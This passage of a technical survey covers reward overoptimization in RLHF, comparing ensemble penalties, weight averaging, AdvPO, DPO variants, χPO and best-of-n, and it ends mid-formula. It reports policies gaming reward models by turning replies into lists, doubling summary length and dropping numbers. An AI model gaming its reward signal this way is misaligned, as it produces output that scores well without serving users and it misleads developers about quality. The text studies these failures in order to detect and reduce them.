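When the ensemble's members were pretrained with different seeds, the best KL weight was lower than for a single model, so the ensemble allowed more optimization. But at a KL weight of 0.01, every policy got worse, and subtracting the standard deviation no longer helped. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores of both kinds of ensemble were still rising at 0.01.

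Eisenstein and colleagues found that about half of the assistant's replies became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human comparisons. Summaries from policies trained on human comparisons doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did not prevent any of these changes, because every member rewarded them.

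The statistics show that the policies had moved far outside the range of the comparisons, though they don't prove that every list was a mistake, because no people rated these outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble represents uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but that far from the data all its members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

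### "Practically eliminates" against "do not eliminate"

Coste and colleagues write that conservative optimization "practically eliminates" overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Helping or Herding?* reports in its subtitle that ensembles "do not eliminate" reward hacking. The two results are compatible, mainly because the papers define true quality differently.

In the first experiment, the gold model supplied the labels and also defined quality. If it scored long answers higher, long answers were better by definition, and a reward model that learned this preference made no error. The reward models' errors came from mislabelled pairs, limited data and small networks. Random mislabelling favours no particular kind of answer, so it is unlikely to give the ensemble members a shared bias. Human labels, however, can consistently favour one kind of answer. In the Reddit comparisons, the preferred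 summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and PPO amplified this difference into a doubling of length.

The choice of judge also affects how often an experiment detects that further optimization made responses worse. Eisenstein and colleagues judged responses with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble. When they instead prompted a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more such cases.

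The training procedures differed too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight with the best final performance for each rule. A developer without a gold model cannot choose the weight this way, so their results are somewhat better than a developer should expect in practice.

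The evidence supports the first paper's claim for errors that differ between members, but not for errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no choice of $\lambda$ changes this. The proof treats each member's score for a response as the response's true quality plus that member's error. If the true quality were higher or lower, and every member's error changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, the scores would stay the same. A developer therefore cannot use the scores alone to distinguish a good response from one that every member overrates, and needs some measure of quality from outside the ensemble.

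### How strong the penalty should be

The three rules look like separate inventions, and neither paper derives the strength of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues obtain all three from one formula. Treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with distribution $p$. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The reward to use in training is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

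$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales the result to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is very large, any change costs too much, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, and $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives exactly

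$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The scores from a real ensemble need not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
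| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.68 | −2.2 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −70.6 |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The expected reward falls to −0.50 and the penalty is 0.93, for a total of 0.43. The variance rule subtracts too little here because variance doesn't reflect that the unusual scores are all low. At $\beta = 0.2$, the adversary puts almost all the weight on the low scores, and the penalty is $0.2\log 5 = 0.32$, for a total of −0.68.

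The variance rule gives −2.2, lower than any member's score. Training would then prefer a response that all ten models score at −1.5, although every one of them scores it below the first response. This problem appears in the example for any $\beta$ below 0.3. (Hahami and colleagues divide by $k-1$ instead of $k$ when they estimate the variance, which makes the two middle values 0.60 and −2.6.)

They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. Five scores give little information about a distribution's shape, and the exact formula, applied to a few scores, gives a value that is too high on average. If the uncertainty is normal, the correct value can be below the lowest of five scores, since five draws often miss the lower tail. But five members are too few to check for normality, so a sensible safeguard is to raise any penalized score below the ensemble's minimum to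 that minimum.

Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so $\lambda$ no longer has to be set separately. This solves the problem with units. If every score doubles, the KL weight has to double to have the same effect, and $\lambda$ then halves as it should.

The resulting penalties are very large, though. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, while they used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 when measuring variance during PPO. Getting $\lambda = 0.5$ requires a $\beta$ of 1, a hundred times the KL weight. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate factor between $\beta$ and the KL weight, but the derivation doesn't determine it, and they report no experiments. They suspect that a tuned $\lambda$ partly makes up for badly calibrated variances. The formula is more useful for adjusting a $\lambda$ that already works than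 for choosing the first one. The exact version works much better with the small $\beta$, since it becomes worst-case optimization, which did about as well as the variance rule in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

Uncertainty alone doesn't imply a penalty. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian view and derive the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which rewards uncertainty. At $\beta = 1$, it scores the example response at 1.79, above the response's mean. The argument for the pessimistic version is again that policy training favors overrated responses.

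### Merging the members into one model

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four reward models, each with about a billion parameters, had 4.04 times the latency of a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this slowdown by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into a single network. If the reward models are linear, the averaged model's score is exactly the mean of their scores. Deep networks are not linear, so averaging their weights could in principle produce a useless model. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are *linearly mode connected*, which means that weights on the straight line between them also work well. Ramé and colleagues report that, in summarization, policies trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against policies trained with a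 single reward model.

Weight averaging is an alternative to a lower bound but can't produce one, because the merged network gives only one score and leaves no disagreement between members to penalize. The members must also share the same pretraining, which excludes the ensembles with different pretraining seeds that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Fu and Xue merge parts of one network instead of whole reward models. They copy its feed-forward layers into eight *experts*. One expert is always active with a fixed weight, usually 0.75, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training on human comparisons, they average the experts into a network of the original size, using learned weights for the seven. Training took twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but the merged network takes the same time to run.

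In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that activated four or six routed experts in training generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four and a weight-averaged model. The gold scores still declined after their peak. In comparisons judged by a small language model, policies trained with the six-expert version beat those trained on the ensemble mean 22% of the time, lost 18% of the time, and tied otherwise. Policies trained with the four-expert version lost to the ensemble-mean policies more often than they won.

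This is weak evidence for merging, because the reward models were inaccurate. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, the ordinary one was right only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged one 57.6%. Both merged versions did worst against the mean, better against the variance rule, and best against the minimum, which suggests that the plain mean was the strongest of the three older rules. Fu and Xue trained on human labels, as did Eisenstein and colleagues. The clearest advantage for penalized rules comes from Coste and colleagues, who used simulated labels, so a developer with human comparisons should take the mean seriously as an alternative.

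Eisenstein's and Ramé's teams both worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one major developer has studied ensembles and weight averaging in detail. This does not show that the company used either method to train a released model.

### Signs of failure during training

The most direct sign of overoptimization is growing disagreement among the ensemble's members on the policy's own responses. A developer should record the members' mean, their standard deviation and the penalized score separately, because the penalized score can keep rising while the standard deviation grows, as long as the mean grows faster than the penalty. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels, the variance increased by a factor of 2.5 during overoptimization. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The agreement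 fell as PPO continued, and it fell more when the KL penalty was weak.

With worst-case optimization, it also helps to record which ensemble member gives the lowest reward. If it is nearly always the same one, the policy is effectively training against a single reward model, and the other four add computation but little protection.

Even if disagreement among the ensemble's members stays steady during training, the policy may have found an error that they all share. A developer can look for this by comparing simple statistics of the policy's responses, such as their length, the share of lists, the amount of copied text and the frequency of numbers, with the ranges in the human comparisons. When a statistic leaves its range, the ensemble is extrapolating, even if its members agree. The developer can also score the responses with a reward model that had different pretraining and isn't part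 of the ensemble. If the ensemble's score rises and the outside model's score doesn't, the gain is probably spurious.

A reward model's validation loss is a poor predictor of whether it will be overoptimized. Of the five 44-million-parameter models that Coste and colleagues trained without label noise, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

Measuring the error that ensemble members share requires a judge from outside the ensemble, but the judge makes errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge's errors are independent of the members' errors, they look like an error shared by all members. For example, if the members' shared error and the judge's error each have variance 0.5, subtracting the judge's score from each member's gives an apparent shared error with variance 1. With two judges whose errors are also independent of each other,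 the developer can compute the members' errors against each judge and take the covariance between the two results. The judges' errors add nothing to this covariance on average, so it comes to 0.5. Two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors, so Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work differently, such as an exact checker and a language model.

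## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward model

Penalizing each response separately amounts to giving each one its worst plausible score, even when no single plausible reward model gives all of them their worst scores. Suppose two reward models are plausible. One scores answer A at 10 and answer B at 0, and the other scores A at 0 and B at 10. Taking the lower score for each answer gives 0 for both, so a policy that gives each answer half of the time is also scored at 0. But if either model is correct, that policy's average reward is 5.

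For any set of plausible reward models $r_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

The left side allows a different worst model for each response, while the right side uses one model for the whole policy. The two sides are equal when the same model gives the lowest score to every response the policy can produce.

The two rules can choose different policies. If both models score a third answer, C, at 3, the response-by-response rule picks C and the whole-policy rule picks the mixture of A and B. The mixture has a higher guaranteed average score, but half of users get a worthless answer, so a developer who cares about the worst individual answer may still prefer C.

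With many prompts, errors can cancel across prompts even if the policy doesn't randomize, although a confidence set for a whole reward function also has to be larger. Suppose a policy answers 100 prompts, and the errors in the 100 estimated rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An ellipsoid that contains all the true rewards with 90% probability has a radius of 10.9. The worst case in the ellipsoid puts the average reward 1.09 below its estimate, which is a tenth of the radius. Separate lower bounds that all hold at once with 90% probability need a margin of 3.09 on each response, so the bound for the whole policy is still much tighter.

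### AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues apply the whole-policy minimum to PPO in a method called Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). It uses their last-layer uncertainty estimate, so it needs only one reward model. The network's features $\phi(x,y)$ stay fixed, and the plausible reward models are those whose last-layer weights $\theta$ satisfy

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le b^2,$$

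where $\hat\theta$ is the trained estimate and $M$ summarizes the features of the responses in the comparisons. AdvPO then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta^\top\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\theta^\top\phi]\Big\} - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second expectation is over *reference responses*, which can be good answers from annotators or samples from the fine-tuned model. If $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the inner minimum is

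$$\hat\theta^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

This is the form of the lower bound in pessimistic MLE, with the average of the reference responses as the reference vector. PPO still needs a score for each response, and it gets one from the worst plausible weights,

$$\theta_{\text{worst}} = \hat\theta - \frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

Suppose the policy's answers differ from the reference answers only by being longer on average, and the worst plausible value of an extra paragraph is one point below the estimate. AdvPO then subtracts two points from an answer that is two paragraphs longer than the reference, and adds one point to an answer that is one paragraph shorter. A per-response penalty would lower both scores, because the value of length is uncertain for both longer and shorter answers. If the policy's answers become shorter than the reference answers on average, $g$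 changes sign and AdvPO's adjustment starts to favour longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues include the reference responses to keep AdvPO from being too pessimistic. They expect the policy to outperform these responses if the responses' average true reward is positive. Whether it is positive can't be determined from comparisons, so the reason for using a reference vector in pessimistic MLE is a safer justification for including the responses.

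The conference version of their paper, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), reports that with simulated labels and no KL penalty, the gold score eventually fell under PPO, while AdvPO kept it high and kept the estimated uncertainty roughly level. In a second kind of test, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. Three people settled ties and conflicting verdicts. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

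| AdvPO against | Assistant, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty per response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3–21.9 | 60–33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO did better in every comparison, but much of its lead on the summaries seems to come from the reference responses. In plain PPO, subtracting the reward of a fixed reference doesn't change which policy is best, so any benefit there must come from steadier training. Against PPO with references, AdvPO's lead has a two-sided $p$-value of about 0.10 on the summaries and 0.06 on the assistant prompts, ignoring ties. Together, these two results are reasonable evidence that pessimism helped.

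The evidence that the whole-policy minimum beats a per-response penalty is weaker. The method with the per-response penalty had no reference responses, so a fair comparison would use AdvPO without them, but the paper's table doesn't include one. On the summaries, AdvPO beat its version without references by more than it beat the per-response method. Zhang and colleagues prove that the whole-policy objective is less conservative, but that doesn't guarantee better responses.

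They also had to choose the size of the confidence set by experiment. They tried $b^2$ at 1, 5, 10 and 15, and kept the value that stopped the uncertainty from growing late in training and gave the highest reward on held-out prompts. This procedure doesn't require a gold model, so a developer can use it in practice.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

A different route to the whole-policy minimum starts from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

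$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z_r(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. We can therefore write the likelihood of the comparisons in terms of the policy alone. If $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, DPO minimizes the average of

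$$-\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training. But its loss depends only on the responses in the comparisons, so it doesn't determine how the model distributes the remaining probability among other responses.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. DPO's loss is smallest when the middle response has probability zero, regardless of how the other two share the rest. A policy that gives the best response half the time and the worst response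 the other half is therefore optimal for DPO, although its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy.

### Imitation as pessimism

Adding a term that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the preferred response removes the ambiguity in this example, because the policy then puts all its probability on the best response. Other researchers had already combined DPO with such an *imitation loss*, the same loss that developers use to fine-tune a model on good answers. Liu and colleagues derive the combination from an adversarial problem:

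$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and the baseline is a policy or set of responses that the data cover. The adversary chooses a reward that scores the policy poorly relative to the baseline, but $\mathcal L(r)$ penalizes rewards that fit the comparisons poorly. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. Zhan and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty, but without a guarantee.

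The derivation has three steps. The first exchanges the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary chooses a reward before the policy responds. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then $\pi_r$, and the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\tau\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-r(x,y) + \tau\log Z_r(x)\big] + \mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

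Replacing $r$ by its expression in terms of $\pi_r$ cancels $\log Z_r(x)$, and $\mathcal L(r)$ becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the problem is now

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\underbrace{-\eta\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{imitation loss}} + \underbrace{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)}_{\text{preference loss}}\Big\}.$$

The adversary favors rewards that are high for the baseline's responses, and the policy that is optimal for such rewards gives those responses high probability, which is why imitation appears. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the comparisons as the baseline. They point out that changing $\tau$ in DPO changes only how much each comparison contributes to an update, whereas imitation changes the update's direction.

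Their guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the reward class and lies between 0 and $R$. It also requires the data to cover the comparator relative to the baseline, as measured by Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. If both $\eta$ and $\tau$ shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, so does the loss against the comparator. As with pessimistic MLE, the constant is very large. For $R = 5$, with the coverage coefficient and the term for the size of the reward class both equal to 1, guaranteeing a loss below one point requires about 750 million comparisons.

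Exchanging the maximum and the minimum requires a further assumption. It is enough for the reward class to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The two reward models from the start of the section show why an assumption is needed. A policy that moves first can guarantee itself 5 by mixing A and B, but if the adversary must first choose one of these two models, the policy can respond to that choice and earn 10. If the class also contains the average of the two models, which scores both answers at 5, the adversary can choose it and limit the policy to 5. A neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent such averages, so the equivalence is not guaranteed for language models.

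Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. The probability of the preferred responses fell substantially under DPO and much less under RPO. This is weak evidence of less overoptimization, because the imitation loss raises this probability directly. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 gave RPO win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO, which could easily be chance. RPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on two public benchmarks for both models. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, RPO averaged 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 on one model and 7.92 to 7.69 on the other.

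### The price of a rare response

Both DPO and RLHF with PPO already penalize KL divergence from the reference policy, but this penalty may not be pessimistic enough. Suppose a policy moves half of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives with probability 0.0001. The KL divergence is only about 3.9 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.2 points at a KL weight of 0.05. The chi-squared divergence, which also appeared in the analysis of conservative Q-learning, is about 2,500. If the response's reference probability were 0.00000001, the KL divergence would be 8.5 nats and the chi-squared divergence 25 million.

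Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence is the better measure of uncertainty when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences on such pairs. For another policy $\pi$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error in its lead over the reference policy to

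$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The error can be up to 50 times as large as on the reference policy's own responses in the first case above, and up to 5,000 times as large in the second. This limit rises by a factor of 100 between the two cases, while the KL penalty only about doubles.

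A penalty proportional to $C_\pi$ is always large enough, apart from a constant, because

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi} \;\le\; \beta C_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every policy and every $\beta > 0$. Subtracting the right side from the estimated lead therefore gives a lower bound for all policies at once. The policy with the highest lower bound is worse than a comparator $\pi^*$ by at most

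$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}} + \beta C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The first two terms come from underestimating the comparator, and the last comes from overestimating the chosen policy. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}})$ makes the total $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$, which is twice the comparator's margin, as in the single-action case.

### A small change to DPO

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. DPO derives a response's reward from $\log z$, where $z$ is the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's. χPO uses

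$$z + \log z$$

instead, and clips the resulting difference between the two responses to the range that the true rewards allow. The $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and one can then no longer recover the reward from the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm prevents this.

Suppose the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1 and the comparisons support a reward one point higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. If the rejected response keeps its old probability, DPO has to make the preferred one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before, but χPO only 8.8 times. For rewards between 0 and 1, χPO's ideal policy raises any response's probability by at most a factor of order $1 + 1/\beta$, while a KL penalty of the same weight allows a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

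With $n$ comparisons, χPO's loss against a comparator is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}/n}$. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the ideal policy for the combined penalty. It also assumes that the rewards the policies imply have a limited range. Unlike Liu and colleagues' result, it doesn't need a convex class, but it still has a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards.

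Choosing $\beta$ is hard because the best value depends on the comparator's coverage, which is unknown. If $\beta$ is chosen without knowing the coverage, the guarantee worsens to order $C_{\pi^*}/\sqrt n$, which is ten times as large as with the best $\beta$ when $C_{\pi^*}$ is 100. Huang and colleagues do not know how to find the best $\beta$ from the data.

They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three training runs.

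| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its usual settings, in the top row, DPO was about as good as χPO. It became much worse with longer training or a smaller weight. Some of this difference arises because the same weight restrains χPO more than DPO. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to badly chosen settings, which matters offline, but it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

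### Four responses and a missing comparison

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem where the KL penalty fails. With 10,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives response A with probability 1/2, B and C with probability 1/20,000 each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has a reward of 0. Either B has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, or the reverse, and the learner considers only these two reward functions.

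There is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the comparisons. The data then can't distinguish the two functions, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Suppose B is the good response but the learner believes C is. We can't expect any method to find B, but a good method should do about as well as always giving A.

| Penalty | Share of A | Share of C | Loss against A |
|---|---|---|---|
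| KL, weight 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0.344 |
| KL, weight 0.11 | 98% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| χPO, weight 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.0004 |

With a KL weight of 0.05, the policy trained with DPO produces the worthless C most of the time, although no comparison included it. The probability of A falls from 50% to 31%, even though A usually won its comparisons with D. Huang and colleagues connect this to the observation that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses.

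The second row shows that a larger KL weight nearly solves this particular problem. Setting the weight to $1/\log n$ makes the loss about $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the guarantee for χPO. Huang and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate construction to rule out every KL weight. The difficulty is that one weight has to suit all prompts. If other prompts have two equally common responses whose rewards differ by 0.14, a policy with a KL weight of 0.11 still gives the worse one 22% of the time and loses 0.03. With 100 million comparisons, the weight could fall only to 0.054, and the loss on prompts of this kind could still be as high as 0.015, depending on the reward gap. The weight for χPO can shrink much faster, as $1/\sqrt n$.

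The imitation loss does not help here either, because B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, so imitating that policy gives no reason to prefer one reward function to the other. If the learner could also consider the average of the two functions, which scores both B and C at 0.5, the imitation loss would favour it, and the policy would give A more than 99.9% of the time. The convexity assumption guarantees that this average is available. A large network can represent far more than two reward functions, so the example probably overstates the danger for language models.

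### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a learner can optimize its estimate without an optimistic bonus or a pessimistic penalty for uncertainty, whether the data are fixed or the learner collects them. The result covers single-step problems with Bradley-Terry preferences and more general ones.

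The disagreement is largely about the objective. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measure success by the true reward alone and use divergence only as a tool. *Greedy Sampling* studies the KL-regularized objective, which includes the KL penalty itself. The ideal policy is then $\pi_{r}$ for the true reward, and the learner returns the policy given by the same formula with the estimated reward.

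This objective makes the problem easier in two ways. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy of this form makes a response more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as probable as the reference policy does. Comparisons sampled from the reference policy therefore cover every policy the learner might return, up to that factor. Second, the suboptimality is exactly $\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy. When the error in the reward is small, the suboptimality grows with the square of that error, so it can shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

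The factor is a serious limitation, since it is about 22,000 at a KL weight of 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05. In the four-response problem with the smaller weight, 10,000 comparisons are far too few for a useful guarantee, so the bad policy there doesn't contradict the theorem. The bounds in *Greedy Sampling* contain a similar exponential factor, and the paper leaves open whether it is necessary.

The argument about coverage also depends on the comparisons coming from the reference policy or one close to it, rather than, for example, a much older model. A KL penalty alone is reasonable when its weight is large and the annotators compared the reference model's own responses. If the weight is small or the responses came from an older model, a developer has good reason to add a penalty based on the comparisons.

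### A pessimistic reward model

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Yinglun Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a trained reward model to be pessimistic, then optimize a policy against it without a KL penalty. On the Reddit summaries, they report that the policy performed well despite its large KL divergence from the reference policy. If this holds on other tasks, a large divergence is harmless as long as the reward model doesn't overrate the responses the policy moves to.

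Any optimizer can use a fixed pessimistic reward, but such a reward cannot always replace the adversary. In the example with two reward models, the pessimistic compromise scores both A and B at 5. The even mixture is optimal for these scores, but so is always giving A, which earns zero reward if the second model is right. Something else, such as a KL penalty, has to keep the policy mixed.

### Preferences that no reward can explain

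All the methods above that use a reward assume that some reward function can represent people's preferences. But a majority of an office may prefer pizza to curry, curry to noodles, and noodles to pizza, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. For such preferences, researchers often look for a *minimax winner*, the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible. If the three majorities are equally large, the minimax winner orders each dish a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against every rival.

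Good data on the winner are no longer enough to identify it as a minimax winner. Suppose pizza has beaten curry in thousands of comparisons, but nobody has compared noodles with anything. A manager who only wants to match the best option she has data on can safely order pizza. But she can't know whether pizza is a minimax winner, because noodles might beat it every time.

Huang and colleagues prove this in general. They construct two problems in which the reference policy covers a winner well, with probability ratios of at most 2. For any method and any amount of data, some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average in at least one of the problems. An iterative version of χPO, in which the policy competes against its own earlier versions, has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition. For every policy, the data must cover some rival that does nearly as well against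 it as the best rival does.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, also develop pessimistic objectives for general preferences, along with two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO. They report that both algorithms resisted overoptimization well in tests on summarization and on training a helpful assistant.

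## Choosing among sampled responses with a penalized score

A developer can also apply pessimism without training the policy, by using it to choose which of $n$ sampled responses to return. Plain best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward model score. The ensemble rules of Coste and colleagues replace that score with a lower bound, but they require several reward models, whereas two more recent methods require only one.

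### How deep best-of-n searches

Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the response with the largest of $n$ such numbers, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. This gives the earlier formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

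This calculation assumes that the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. For long responses, which almost never repeat word for word, the formula is nearly exact.

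The logarithm understates the effect of a large $n$. Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 adds only 2.3 nats, but it raises the chance of drawing a response that has probability 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy from 9.5% to 63%. If the reward model mistakenly gives that response the top score, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears.

The concentrability coefficient from the analysis of chi-squared preference optimization reflects this danger better. For best-of-n it is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on ordinary samples, its average error on the selected responses can therefore be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, which is about 22 times $\varepsilon$ at $n = 1{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected response beats a fresh sample, by the reward model's own scores, with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, so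 going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises this limit only from 99.0% to 99.9%.

### Restraining the distribution of selected responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a developer can get from a fixed reward model with error $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and let $C$ be the concentrability coefficient of the comparator policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n loses at most

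$$\frac{RC}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt n$$

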